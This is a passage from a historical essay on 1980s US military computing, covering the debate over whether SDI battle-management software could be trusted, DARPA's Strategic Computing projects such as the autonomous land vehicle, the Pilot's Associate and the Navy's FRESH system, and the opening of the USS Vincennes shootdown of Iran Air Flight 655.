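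According to Bowyer, in *Video Review*, Parnas repeated his case about trust and added that SDI would leave the United States in a weaker position. Weizenbaum said that nobody can write software for a system whose specifications are unknowable in advance. Seitz replied that feasibility depended heavily on the design, and he outlined the hierarchy. Cohen suggested that the software's size might even become "an asset rather than a liability". That makes sense if the system has many small parts that can stand in for one another. Cohen also cited the space shuttle as a system that needed large, complex software. Parnas answered that NASA could delay a launch at the last second, but the president could not call Moscow to delay a war.

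The two sides took different goals from Reagan's speech. Parnas held the program to the promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete. Seitz relied on Reagan's call for research to "begin to eliminate the threat" from nuclear missiles. A shield that stopped most of an attack might meet Seitz's standard but would fail Parnas's.

Parnas and the panel disagreed surprisingly little about software, as Horning had found in August, and the panel thanked Parnas in its report. They differed over whether arranging the system's parts better could make up for imperfect programs.

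Bowyer judges that Parnas was essentially right and that Seitz did not refute him. He summarizes the debate as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". That may be fair to what Seitz said that evening, but not to the panel's report, which discusses testing at length. The panel had an answer to Parnas only if tests of the parts can substitute for a test of the whole.

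### Do tests of the parts add up?

Parnas and Lipton debated this at Stanford on 19 December 1985. Dave Caulkins, a CPSR member, described the debate in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), an online newsletter, and warned that his account might be biased or mistaken. Lipton went further than the panel's report and proposed having no overall battle-management system. Each satellite would have its own sensors, weapons and computers, and any messages between satellites would be only advisory. Different companies could write the programs, and Lipton joked that the KGB could write one. He compared the result to the American banking system, which has many independent parts and works reasonably well although nobody has ever tested it as a whole.

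Parnas replied that the satellites would form a system whether or not anyone called it one. He argued that the task was so hard that the defense would need all the information it could get, which meant the satellites would have to exchange data and would affect one another. He also told a story about a fraudulent $38,000 check with one bank's name and another's magnetic code. The two banks sent it back and forth until the thief was long gone. Lipton answered that the banking system had not collapsed.

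Lipton's answer works well for banks because they can absorb a loss of $38,000. A missile defense meant only to make an attacker uncertain could also tolerate small failures, but not a fault that disabled most of its satellites at once. Testing satellites individually is a poor way to find such a fault.

In one hypothetical fleet of 100 satellites, each satellite fails independently one time in ten, so at least 80 will work in more than 999 attacks out of 1,000. In a second fleet of the same size, all the satellites work in nine attacks out of ten, and in the tenth something about the attack defeats them all. An engineer who tests one satellite at a time against a realistic range of attacks will find a 90 percent success rate for both fleets, and so will miss the second fleet's one-in-ten chance of failing completely.

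The physicist Richard Garwin, who also spoke at Stanford, described a trick that could defeat every satellite in this way. The Soviet Union had many old rockets that it could launch as decoys. It could also program its real missiles to stagger in flight so that they looked like the old ones, and put warheads on a few of the decoys so that the defense could not safely ignore any of them. Satellites that relied on the same signs to recognize a missile would all make the same mistake.

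Programs from different companies would offer some protection, since they might not all react to the trick in the same way. But all the companies would get their information about Soviet missiles from the same intelligence agencies, and would make the same mistake if that information was wrong. The Eastport Study Group recognized a related danger and recommended research into whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same errors. If they do, that would be an argument against relying on separately written programs.

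Parnas made the same objection to the layers of the defense. SDI's planners multiplied the success rates of successive layers as though the layers would fail independently, and he said nobody had shown that they would. At another MIT forum, on 21 October 1985, James Ionson, the SDI office's director of science and technology, gave estimates of this kind for an attack by 1,400 missiles with ten warheads each, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

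| Layer | Ionson's success rate | What gets through | What gets through if every rate is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost phase | 90% | 140 missiles | 770 missiles |
| Release of warheads | 80% | 280 warheads | 4,620 warheads |
| Midcourse | 70% | 84 warheads | 3,003 warheads |
| Start of reentry | 80% | 17 warheads | 1,802 warheads |
| Within the atmosphere | 95% | about 1 warhead | 946 warheads |

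The last column is a calculation added to Ionson's figures. It shows what would happen if a single fault, such as a wrong assumption about Soviet warheads, halved each layer's performance. About 950 warheads would then reach the United States, whereas Ionson expected roughly one. Vera Kistiakowsky, an MIT physicist, told him that his percentages were purely hypothetical. Ionson cautioned that the defense's effectiveness would depend on the size of the attack.

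Experience with military networks also suggested that parts that work well separately may work poorly once connected. In a 1990 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Reginald Adams describes an exercise on the Pentagon's worldwide command network. The network carried messages satisfactorily in routine operation, but its performance fell sharply when more regional centers joined. An Eastport-style defense would have sent fewer messages between its parts, which would have reduced this risk without removing it.

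Despite Parnas's objection, decentralization would have contained many ordinary faults and made the programs simpler. But the panel's inference from the parts to the whole is valid only to the extent that the parts are independent, and a capable enemy would look for whatever they had in common.

### The assessment of 1988

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published the most thorough official review of the dispute in 1988. OTA had no stake in the panel's design, though SDI's supporters already distrusted the office because of Ashton Carter's paper. It agreed with Parnas on the main point, finding that there might always be unanswerable questions about how dependable the software was and how far the country could trust any estimate of that.

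OTA judged that the probability of the system failing catastrophically in its first, and presumably only, use in a real war was large enough to take seriously. The system might not even pass the more realistic peacetime tests engineers could devise, because its software was so complex, its requirements kept changing, and it would control new kinds of equipment. OTA did not expect software engineering to improve fast enough to change this in the foreseeable future.

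OTA also sided with Parnas about the telephone network, judging that it had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. OTA's warning about SDI was a judgment, and OTA did not quantify the probability. Like Parnas's argument, the warning is a stronger objection to a shield meant to replace deterrence than to one meant to strengthen it.

The SDI office responded by organizing a National Test Bed in 1988 to simulate attacks and run battle-management software against them. By then, Adams reports, some analysts had raised the Fletcher study's estimate of 10 million lines of code to more than 40 million. He also cites an estimate that a programmer who fixes one error has a 5 to 50 percent chance of introducing another.

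### From a shield to Brilliant Pebbles

By the late 1980s the SDI office had divided the shield into three phases, and only the last was meant to achieve anything like Reagan's goal. The first would make Soviet planners less confident that an attack would succeed. The second would protect important military targets, such as missile silos and command centers. The third would end the threat from nuclear missiles, unless the Soviet Union had already agreed to give them up.

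The first phase relied partly on large satellites that each carried several rockets. These satellites would have been expensive and easy for the Soviet Union to find and attack. In 1985, the Eastport group had asked whether 400 satellites weighing 10,000 kilograms each would be better than 40,000 weighing 100 kilograms each. It had no firm answer but suspected that many small satellites would survive better and might be cheaper to build.

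Lowell Wood and Edward Teller, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, took this idea close to its limit with a proposal called Brilliant Pebbles. Each pebble was a small interceptor that would orbit alone with its own sensors and computer. Once a person had authorized the defense to fire, a pebble could find a missile and steer into it without instructions from a command center. By 1990 the SDI office had chosen the pebbles to replace the larger satellites in the first phase.

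Brilliant Pebbles was the most decentralized design that SDI seriously considered, and it would have greatly simplified battle management. The loss of one pebble would hardly have mattered, and engineers could have tested individual pebbles in flight. But the plan depended on mass production to keep the price down, so the pebbles would have been nearly identical, and an attack that fooled one would probably have fooled the others. They would have lacked the variety of hardware and software that the Eastport group wanted as protection against shared errors.

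As the designs became more modest, so did the threat they were meant to stop.

| Period | Design | Attack it was meant to face |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1985 | Several layers of weapons, with a shared record of every object as the ideal | The whole Soviet missile force |
| 1987–1989 | First phase, with rockets on large satellites and on the ground | A Soviet attack, of which it would stop only part |
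| 1990 | First phase, with Brilliant Pebbles in place of the large satellites | The same |
| 1991–1992 | About 1,000 pebbles, plus interceptors on the ground | Up to 200 warheads, launched by accident or by a smaller country |
| From 1993 | Mainly ground-based defenses | Short-range missiles first, with research on small attacks against the United States |

President George H. W. Bush announced in January 1991 that SDI would shift its focus to defending against limited attacks. That winter's Gulf War, in which Patriot missiles were fired at Iraqi rockets, drew more attention to short-range threats. Late in the year Congress told the Pentagon to aim for a ground-based defense and kept Brilliant Pebbles out of the initial plan. On 13 May 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's secretary of defense, declared the Star Wars era over and renamed the SDI Organization the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization.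 Work on Brilliant Pebbles ended that year. By then the United States had spent about $30 billion on SDI.

### Why the program ended

A full shield would have had to be very large because a satellite in low orbit spends most of its time far from any given launch site. The Eastport Study Group calculated that if each weapon could reach 2,000 kilometers, only about 10 percent of the weapons in orbit could fire at missiles rising from an area 1,000 by 2,000 kilometers. If each pebble had that range and destroyed one missile, it would take 14,000 pebbles to stop 1,400 missiles launched together. If the Soviet Union launched them all from one place, only 2.5 percent of the pebbles would be within reach, and 56,000 would be needed. Fast-burning missiles would also have shortened the weapons' reach.

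Those numbers determined the cost of a full shield. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to Reagan, had insisted that stopping an additional warhead should cost less than building one. Major Worden of the SDI office said at Stanford that the office now expected defense to be about ten times cheaper than offense. He put the price of a deployed warhead at $20 million to $30 million and thought fast-burning rockets would raise it to about $100 million. The office never had a working defense, so it could not check its estimate of what defense would cost.

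The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 also barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying space-based missile defenses. The Reagan administration argued in 1985 that the treaty allowed tests of new technologies, but Congress held the program to the stricter reading. The United States could not have deployed Brilliant Pebbles without changing the treaty or leaving it, and it did not leave until 2002.

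The collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991 removed the enemy that the shield was meant to stop. This best explains why the program wound down when it did. Physics, cost and the treaty better explain why the United States still had no space-based weapons in orbit more than eight years after Reagan's speech. Some of Reagan's supporters say that SDI helped bring the Soviet Union down by drawing it into an expensive competition, but it could have done so without working software.

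Software played at most an indirect part in the end of SDI. The program's battle-management software was never finished, so its failure was not the reason for the cancellation. Doubts about the software strengthened the case for independent interceptors, but Brilliant Pebbles also appealed to the SDI office because it promised to be cheaper and harder to destroy.

The United States never built SDI, so neither Parnas's doubts about its software nor the Eastport group's confidence in its own design was ever tested. Deployment alone would not have settled the dispute, because only a nuclear war could have shown whether the software worked.

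Later missile defenses had a much smaller task. By about 2000, according to Bowyer, planners were preparing for a handful of warheads with simple decoys from a hostile state, or an accidental launch of a few warheads by Russia or China. A country can afford many spare interceptors against so few warheads, so some failures matter less. Even so, only 6 of 20 attempts to hit a target had succeeded in the preceding 15 years. None of those tests had used uncooperative targets or a real battle-management system that combined data from many sensors.

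We can therefore learn little about the original forecast from these defenses. The United States had dropped the goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete and continued to rely on retaliation to deter a large attack. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a new missile defense that would again include interceptors in orbit and defend against major powers as well as small ones. The order also committed the United States to keeping its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack.

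## What became of the vehicle, the pilot's aid and the fleet planners?

Contractors at least partly built all three Strategic Computing applications, so the applications' record is easier to judge than SDI's. DARPA canceled the land vehicle in 1988. The Pilot's Associate ran until 1992 and never went into service. The Navy was routinely using part of the fleet system at Pearl Harbor by 1987. All three had the same sponsor and drew on much the same research, so comparing them is a fair way to learn which military tasks suited 1980s computers.

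### How the land vehicle drove

Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official behind the vehicle, deliberately gave it a hard schedule. According to Roland and Shiman, he asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when, found their answers far too cautious, and "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and the two sides settled on dates that Kelly thought were too easy and the researchers thought were too hard.

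In August 1984 the aerospace company Martin Marietta won the contract to build the vehicle, for $10.6 million over 42 months. It put a fiberglass box 14 feet long and 10 feet high on an eight-wheeled chassis, with a video camera at the front. Three programs drove it:

1. **Vision** searched each camera image for the edges of the road and calculated a line of points down the middle. Engineers called this list of points a scene model.
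2. **Reasoning** compared the new scene model with earlier ones. If they agreed, it worked out a path. If the new one looked unreliable, or if Vision had produced nothing, it made up a substitute from stored data.
3. **Control** compared the path with the vehicle's actual position and course, then adjusted the engine, brakes and steering.

DARPA added a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first planned one, perhaps to have something to show at the congressional budget hearings. The vehicle drove 1,016 meters along a paved road in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace that DARPA said was 100 times faster than any earlier self-driving vehicle. Vision controlled the vehicle for 870 meters, or 86 percent of the way, above the 75 percent DARPA required. Reasoning overrode Vision 18 times, mostly for less than a meter. If those overrides account for the other 146 meters, a few of them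 must have been long.

The vision system produced 238 scene models during the run, or one about every four and a half seconds. That was enough at walking pace, but at 60 kilometers an hour, the speed DARPA eventually wanted, the vehicle would have traveled 74 meters between models.

In the next demonstration, in November 1985, DARPA did not allow Reasoning to override Vision. The vehicle had to drive at up to 10 kilometers an hour, take a sharp curve, stop at an intersection, turn around and drive back. Martin Marietta added a stored map of the roads and a laser scanner that measured the distance to whatever lay ahead. The vehicle passed, although it often behaved erratically. Its engineers blamed the complexity of the software, which by then had at least 25,000 lines of code running on ten processors.

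### Shadows, sunlight and dirt

Following a road turned out to be much harder than Kelly or Martin Marietta had expected. The vision program could tell pavement from the dirt on the shoulders, but it lost the edge when heavy vehicles tracked dirt onto the pavement. It also had trouble with tree shadows, asphalt patches, and the glitter of the low fall sun on polished pebbles in the road surface. It could find the edge of a road on one day and miss it on another.

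Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh had similar problems with a smaller vehicle in a city park. Its program sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads because trunks have sharp edges, and the researchers had to mark the real road with masking tape. These failures are clear cases of brittleness, and they happened on familiar ground with no enemy trying to deceive the machine.

The University of Maryland, which supplied the vehicle's first vision software, wrote four road-following programs in succession.

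| Program | What it did well | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point | Worked in the laboratory | On a real road, it sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself |
| Flat earth | Ran quickly | Was relatively inaccurate, and worked only on flat ground |
| Hill and dale | Handled uneven ground | Did not work on curves |
| Zero bank | Handled uneven ground and curves | Ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers |

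The trouble with the flat-earth program is easy to work out. A single camera measures directions, so the program needs an assumption to turn a direction into a distance. If the ground is flat,

*distance = height of the camera / tan(angle below the horizontal)*

Suppose the camera is 3 meters up and the edge of the road appears 10 degrees below the horizontal. The formula puts the edge 17 meters away, but if the road climbs at a 5 percent grade, the edge is only about 13 meters away. For a point 5 degrees below the horizontal, the formula gives 34 meters and the true distance is about 22. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the formula wrongly assumes the ground is flat. Brian Smith had warned about this gap between model and world.

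A faster computer could have run the zero-bank program, so DARPA was partly right to rely on better hardware. But speed alone would not have enabled the software to identify which bright patches were pebbles and which shadows were harmless. Roland and Shiman conclude that computer vision fell further short of its goals than any other part of the AI work in DARPA's program, and gained the least from extra computing power. The Defense Science Board's task force had expected this in 1984.

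### Demonstrations in place of research

DARPA expected the vehicle to show Congress and the Army what the program could achieve, and to let university researchers try their software on a real road. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, considered the vehicle "a real stretch". But according to the Good Science Project, which studies how agencies fund research, he also thought such trials would expose weak ideas sooner than laboratory work could.

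The demonstrations soon displaced the trials. Martin Marietta ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration. Because Kelly invited reporters, a failure would have embarrassed the whole program, so the company avoided risky new software. It also began to tailor its work to the task in each demonstration. One subcontractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, so the company could not even test it in a parking lot. Because the milestones rewarded speed, Martin Marietta also neglected research that was best done slowly, such as how to divide an image into meaningful parts.

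Outside researchers had trouble using the vehicle even when it was available. The computers at Martin Marietta, the vehicle's builder, did not run Unix, the universities' usual operating system, and were not connected to the ARPANET, the network that linked them. DARPA had made things worse by hiring the builder a year before it signed some of the vision researchers, so the company had to start with off-the-shelf equipment.

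Carnegie Mellon responded by proposing its own vehicle, a converted Chevrolet van called Navlab. Chuck Thorpe, who led the work, said it had "onboard power, onboard computers, onboard sensors, and onboard graduate students". In early tests it moved at 10 centimeters a second. Nobody expected it to impress reporters, so the researchers could try methods that were slow or likely to fail. DARPA paid for one van and canceled plans for up to four more when its budget shrank.

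By 1987 Martin Marietta had rebuilt its vehicle, and relations with the universities had improved. That summer a team from Hughes, another contractor, got the vehicle to drive across open country on a route it had planned from a digital map, around gullies, bushes and steep slopes. No autonomous vehicle had done that before. In November it averaged 14 kilometers an hour on the road, with a top speed of 20, and steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8 kilometers an hour.

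The next day, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met to decide the vehicle's future. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but called the program "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle only as a test bed for researchers. Few came, and most who did wanted images from its sensors to take home. The test bed would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year, and the Army had no plans for robotic combat vehicles. The vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, as one officer complained, but it was built as an experiment. DARPA canceled the vehicle in April 1988.

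When DARPA gave up on the vehicle, its top speed on a road it knew was still a third of what DARPA wanted across open country, and every gain had required another special-purpose program. But it had improved a great deal in three years and had just had its best season, so a defender could fairly argue that DARPA gave up too early. In 1991 Carnegie Mellon's researchers still reported that no single vision system could handle every kind of road. The university kept working, and a later Navlab reached 62 miles an hour on the highway with neural networks, a technique that Strategic Computing had largely passed over. In *DARPA's Impact on AI*, Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) describe the vehicle and the Pilot's Associate as projects that "did not succeed". They drew partly on their own time at DARPA, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh.

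CPSR had predicted that DARPA would arm its autonomous vehicles. DARPA never armed the land vehicle, but in the summer of 1986 it hired seven teams of contractors to work on "smart weapons", including an unmanned aircraft that would find and attack targets far behind enemy lines. Roland and Shiman remark that CPSR had predicted just this use for the land vehicle. They also conclude that Strategic Computing never produced such weapons, so the critics were right about what DARPA wanted but expected it too soon.

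### Five programs in one cockpit

The Air Force was much keener on the Pilot's Associate than the Army was on the vehicle. Its laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, supervised the work closely. Lockheed led a team of contractors working on air-to-air combat, and McDonnell Aircraft led another working on attacks on ground targets. Each paid half its own costs because it hoped for an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter.

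The program's chief engineer and its manager, Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, describe it as a set of cooperating expert systems with two assessors, two planners and an interface to the pilot:

- Situation assessment judged the threats outside the aircraft.
- System status monitored the aircraft itself.
- Mission planning worked out the route.
- Tactics planning proposed responses to immediate threats.
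- The pilot interface chose what to display and kept track of what the pilot was doing.

In a simulated flight in March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. The computers needed 180 minutes to process the 30-minute flight. The Good Science Project does not count this as a delay, because the planners had expected fast enough computers to be available by about 1990.

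McDonnell's version did much worse. Lizza, Banks and their colleague M. A. Whelan gave an unusually frank account of it in AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), the proceedings of a NATO conference. In June 1988, the system took about two hours to compute each minute of simulated flight, so Lockheed's half-hour flight would have taken two and a half days. McDonnell's team demonstrated only one of the six parts of its planned mission.

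McDonnell's engineers had designed the software for a computer they expected Strategic Computing to deliver, with many processors sharing one memory, so they broke their rules into very small pieces that could run side by side. In the meantime they had seven ordinary machines. The flight simulation advanced one step, each expert system ran, and each then sent its changes to all the others before the next step could begin. The machines spent much of their time copying data and waiting.

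The engineers fixed this mainly by giving up the advanced features of their expert-system software. They used larger rules and more conventional code, and let the parts run without waiting for one another. In February 1989 the new version kept up with a simulated flight in a full cockpit. But the engineers called it "a functional skeleton" and said the only credible claim was that performance had improved impressively.

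One serious omission involved the map the route planner relied on, which showed how dangerous each point was. The computers had taken several minutes to draw it before the flight began, but in real combat the program would have had to update it whenever a new missile site appeared. The simulated aircraft flew at 450 knots, or about 14 kilometers a minute, so it could have passed the site before the updated map was ready.

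### Conflicting advice

Lockheed's engineers ran into another problem when they combined their expert systems. Each system had its own objective, so they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. For example, even when both followed their rules correctly, the tactics planner might recommend a hard turn toward an enemy fighter while the mission planner, which tracked fuel, recommended heading home.

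The engineers' remedy was a plan-and-goal graph, a diagram that links each goal to the plans that could achieve it and each plan to the smaller goals it requires. "Survive the missile" might lead to "turn away", "release flares" and "jam the radar". When the pilot acts, the program finds the plans the action could belong to and works upward to the likely goal. If he turns hard and reaches for the flares, the program infers that he is evading a missile, and the interface can hold back the fuel advice until he has finished.

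This was an advance because the pilot's actions could settle the disagreement without his having to type or explain anything. It also has the usual weakness of systems built from written rules. If a pilot turns hard for a reason that isn't in the graph, the program will match the turn to the wrong goal and may hide advice he needs. DARPA's planners had proposed explanations as the safeguard against bad advice, but a pilot under fire has no time to read them.

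### Testing the Pilot's Associate

By 1991 the Air Force also had to ask how it would know that the pilot's aid was safe to fly with. In a passage quoted by the Good Science Project, Banks and Lizza acknowledged that verification and validation of such systems was an area "lacking techniques" and was "quickly becoming a program issue". Validation means showing that a system does what its users need. The official report on the NATO conference reached the same conclusion about the whole field.

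*Verification and validation testing of the Pilot's Associate* (Geddes, 1991) lists the steps Lockheed's team was taking to address the problem: simulated combat on computers, tests of single units and subsystems, prototype tests, tests with pilots, speed tests, and finally an evaluation of how well pilots performed with the system. This was a sensible program that would have caught many errors, but it consisted of tests, most of them in simulated conditions, and so had the limits Parnas had described. Banks and Lizza could therefore be right that methods were lacking, even though Lockheed was testing extensively. Banks and Lizza were also writing about a machine that only gave advice and performed chores, with a trained pilot in the cockpit.

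DARPA changed the program's direction soon after its successful 1988 demonstration. A presidential commission had urged the agency to build prototypes for actual use, and DARPA told the Air Force to aim for a product that would fit an existing aircraft and run on available computers. Lizza complained that the team could no longer "explore, create, postulate, and fail". Lockheed's engineers switched to more conservative software.

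The final version of the pilot's aid was demonstrated in June 1992, and the official verdict was "unqualified success". Lizza thought the program had failed, and said the behavior of the cockpit displays was "anything but intelligent or intuitive".

The change of direction probably made the final product duller, but it does not explain everything that went wrong. According to the Good Science Project, the software still could not do some key tasks, such as recognizing some maneuvers and predicting where each aircraft would be afterward. The Good Science Project nevertheless considers the money well spent, because the work showed researchers which problems they still had to solve.

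The Army thought the pilot's aid was worth another try. *User acceptance of an intelligent user interface* describes its Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million program to extend the earlier work to helicopters.

### The room at Pearl Harbor

The fleet system began as the most ambitious of the three. DARPA planned for it to guess the enemy's intentions, simulate battles and write operation plans. The Navy and DARPA divided the work between a headquarters system at Pearl Harbor and another aboard an aircraft carrier. The headquarters system was to have five expert systems, and the developers started with the most ordinary one, FRESH, which kept track of which ships in the Pacific Fleet were ready for duty and helped the staff assign them.

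In 1985 the Navy set up a test bed in a room near the fleet's headquarters. It received the same data as the headquarters, but engineers isolated it so that it could not affect real operations. Developers installed an early version of FRESH there in June 1986. Experienced officers and technicians used it, told the developers what was wrong, and then tried the corrected version. They could ask it questions in English through a program with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words, including the Navy's own terms.

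From the start, Pearl Harbor had the protection that NORAD added only after its 1979 false alarm. The arrangement also gave FRESH the history of use and repair that Parnas considered the only real basis for trusting software. If FRESH recommended a ship that was in dry dock, an officer who knew the fleet could notice the mistake, and at worst someone would have to send the programmers a note.

By 1987 FRESH could do in about 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours, and the Navy was using it routinely to monitor its ships. This was the best result of any of the original applications, but the time saved doesn't show that the decisions were good. Officers kept using the system after seeing it make mistakes, which is stronger evidence of its quality.

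FRESH was also only one of five planned programs. Work on the second, an expert system that compared American and enemy forces, began nearly a year late, in August 1987. The programs for simulating campaigns, writing operation plans and developing strategy were delayed until 1988. Roland and Shiman credit battle management with giving the Navy two useful expert systems. The Navy's success is therefore weak evidence about whether a computer could have guessed an enemy admiral's intentions.

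The version for ships went aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson* in early 1986. After exercises that May, the Navy judged it useful and took an improved version on a six-month tour of the western Pacific, even though it could not keep up with events in real time.

Most of the knowledge the system needed was secret, and its developers at Carnegie Mellon neither had nor wanted security clearances. They built each version with invented data and sent it to a Navy laboratory in San Diego, which added the real knowledge. The laboratory removed everything classified before sending the system back for improvement, so the developers never saw how the Navy was using their work. To make up for this, the Navy sent staff to Pittsburgh for long stays. The system improved, but more slowly than one whose users could show the developers what was on the screen.

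### Army plans and Gulf War cargo

The Army, which had ignored the vehicle, agreed in 1985 to help pay for its own planning system, AirLand Battle Management. An army corps needed about three days to prepare a battle plan, and DARPA hoped to cut that to two hours. The MITRE Corporation built one of the program's prototypes for a division in Washington State, and its users gave it enthusiastic reviews. DARPA planned to hand the whole program over to the Army by 1990.

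The boldest claim for Strategic Computing concerns DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which helped the military plan how to load and move its forces. Roland and Shiman write that DART "is said to have contributed enough" to the Gulf War of 1991 to justify everything the program had spent on artificial intelligence, so they are reporting someone else's opinion. The claim is plausible. DARPA spent roughly $20 million a year on the program's artificial-intelligence research in 1986 and 1987, and at that rate ten years of research would have cost about $200 million. Moving half a million troops and their equipment to the Gulf was expensive enough that a better plan could have saved that much. But a plausible saving is weaker evidence than the Navy's comparison of 90 minutes with 15 hours, which describes a particular task before and after.

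DART fits the pattern seen at Pearl Harbor. It worked with lists of cargo, ships and aircraft that people had already put into a form a computer could use, so it didn't have to recognize roads, as the vehicle did.

### Why the Navy used its system

The three original applications differed in several ways at once.

| | Land vehicle | Pilot's Associate | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Recognize roads and obstacles outdoors | Assess a fight and advise the pilot | Track ships' readiness and suggest assignments |
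| Time to notice an error | Seconds or less | Seconds | Hours |
| Person's role during the task | None | Decides on most actions | Decides on all assignments |
| What engineers tested it on | A test site near Denver | Simulated flights | The fleet's live data |
| Military support | Little | Strong | Strong |
| Result | Canceled in 1988 | Ended in 1992, never in service | In routine use by 1987 |

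Military support, which Roland and Shiman stress, explains only part of what happened to these programs. The vehicle lacked the Army's support, so nobody defended it when money ran short. But the Air Force supported the Pilot's Associate for years and still did not put it into a cockpit.

Leaving the decision to a person was not enough either, since the pilot kept most decisions and the pilot's aid still failed to reach service. Human control was more useful at Pearl Harbor because a staff officer had the time and independent knowledge to check the program's advice. He could compare a suggested assignment with what he knew, telephone the ship, or do the job the old way. A pilot with seconds to spare has to accept the advice or ignore it, and if he ignores it there is little reason to carry the program.

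The tasks also differed in how much of the world the program had to understand. The Navy already kept records of its ships' names, positions and repairs. The vehicle had to recognize a shadow on a road, and the pilot's aid had to recognize the beginning of an enemy's turn, without any such labels. DARPA's expert systems worked best where people had already labeled the information, which supports CPSR's earlier argument about common sense.

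There are too few cases to tell which difference mattered most. Pearl Harbor had the narrow task, the spare time and the live data, and these probably reinforced one another. Live data is easier to collect when a mistake does no harm, and a program that does only one thing is easier to correct. The *Carl Vinson* provides a partial test. Its system had a broader task than FRESH and was developed with invented data, yet the Navy found it worth taking to sea. That suggests the unhurried setting and the officers' corrections mattered a good deal.

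The Navy used FRESH in peacetime, when no enemy was feeding it false reports or destroying its communications, so none of this is evidence of how it would have performed in war.

### The quiet end of Strategic Computing

Strategic Computing ran short of money halfway through. In December 1985 a new law forced automatic cuts across the federal budget, and Reagan exempted SDI from them, so other military research lost more. DARPA had planned to spend $150 million on Strategic Computing in fiscal 1986 but had about $104 million available. SDI's exemption added to the program's cuts, though critics had suspected the program of being a front for SDI. The SDI office later paid for some of the program's work on parallel computers.

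The cuts delayed the parallel machines that the applications needed, and some insiders blamed the cuts for the program's disappointments. That explanation is fair for the fleet and vehicle projects, which did not get all the computers they had expected. It is less convincing for computer vision, where a lack of ideas held researchers back more than a lack of processors.

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, held that view about artificial intelligence in general. He thought it was possible in principle but compared the current effort to rowing to the moon, where adding more rowers does not help. He wanted DARPA to wait for promising technologies to emerge and then back them, and he saw that promise in parallel computing. His office's spending on artificial intelligence and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

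Schwartz was too sweeping, because some of the research was going well. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a program that recognized 1,000 spoken words with 95 percent accuracy, though processing took ten times as long as the speech itself. Roland and Shiman judge that speech recognition and the understanding of written English met or exceeded the goals of 1983. But two companies had failed to deliver the general-purpose expert system that Strategic Computing had promised, and that failure affected every layer above it in DARPA's stack.

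In 1989 Stephen Squires, who ran the work on parallel computers, drafted a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing. It moved machine intelligence from its own place near the top of the program to a heading under software. DARPA never released the plan. The agency had stopped publishing annual reports on Strategic Computing after 1988, and in March 1990 its director testified to Congress about the budget without mentioning the program by name. The work on parallel computers moved into a new federal effort on high-performance computing, whose main purpose was scientific calculation. The budget line for Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993.

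Roland and Shiman conclude that the program "failed for want of connection". It produced good components but never joined them into the intelligent machines it had promised. They count at least eight attempts to manage the program, none of which lasted. They think Kahn understood research better than Cooper did, because the applications that worked were the ones the technology happened to allow. They still believe the program spent its money about as well as any government research program.

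"Connection" describes the problem with the Pilot's Associate well, since its parts existed but interfered with one another. It fits the vehicle less well. Better management could have brought the university researchers to Denver sooner, but the researchers did not yet have an all-weather vision program for Martin Marietta to connect. Roland and Shiman partly concede this when they write that such components have to be invented before anyone can plan how to join them.

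They also recommend that Congress require a review whenever a program of this size ends. Congress had wanted dates and military applications before it would pay for Strategic Computing, but after DARPA had spent a billion dollars, Congress did not ask whether the agency had met those dates or produced those applications.

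## Did automated weapons then in service fail as predicted?

SDI never fought a battle, and the Navy relied on FRESH only in peacetime, so the forecasts about combat have to be tested against other weapons. The armed forces already had two highly automated air defenses in the 1980s, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot. Both ran conventional software, and neither belonged to Strategic Computing or SDI. Their record bears on what planners and critics expected about speed, software errors and human control, but not on what they expected of expert systems. It also can't show how often such weapons fail, because investigators rarely examine operations in which nothing went wrong.

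### The Vincennes and the airliner

Aegis links a ship's radar, computers and missiles, and can automate most of the work from tracking a target to firing at it. But people made the decisions on 3 July 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai. The flight had taken off 27 minutes late from an airport that Iran's air force also used, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. The cruiser had entered Iranian waters. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the admiral who approved gunfire against the boats did not know that.

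The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the airliner's seven minutes in the air from the ship's data tapes and its crew's testimony. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Local time | What the data tapes show | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | Aircraft 47 miles away at 900 feet | Began to track it |
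| 9:50 | Climbing, with a civilian identification code | Announced an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 9:51 | 28 miles away | Told headquarters the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the plane turned |
| 9:52 | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain held his fire |
| Late in 9:53 | Between 15 and 12 miles away, still climbing | Reported that the plane was descending |
| 9:54:05 | About 9 miles away, above 13,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
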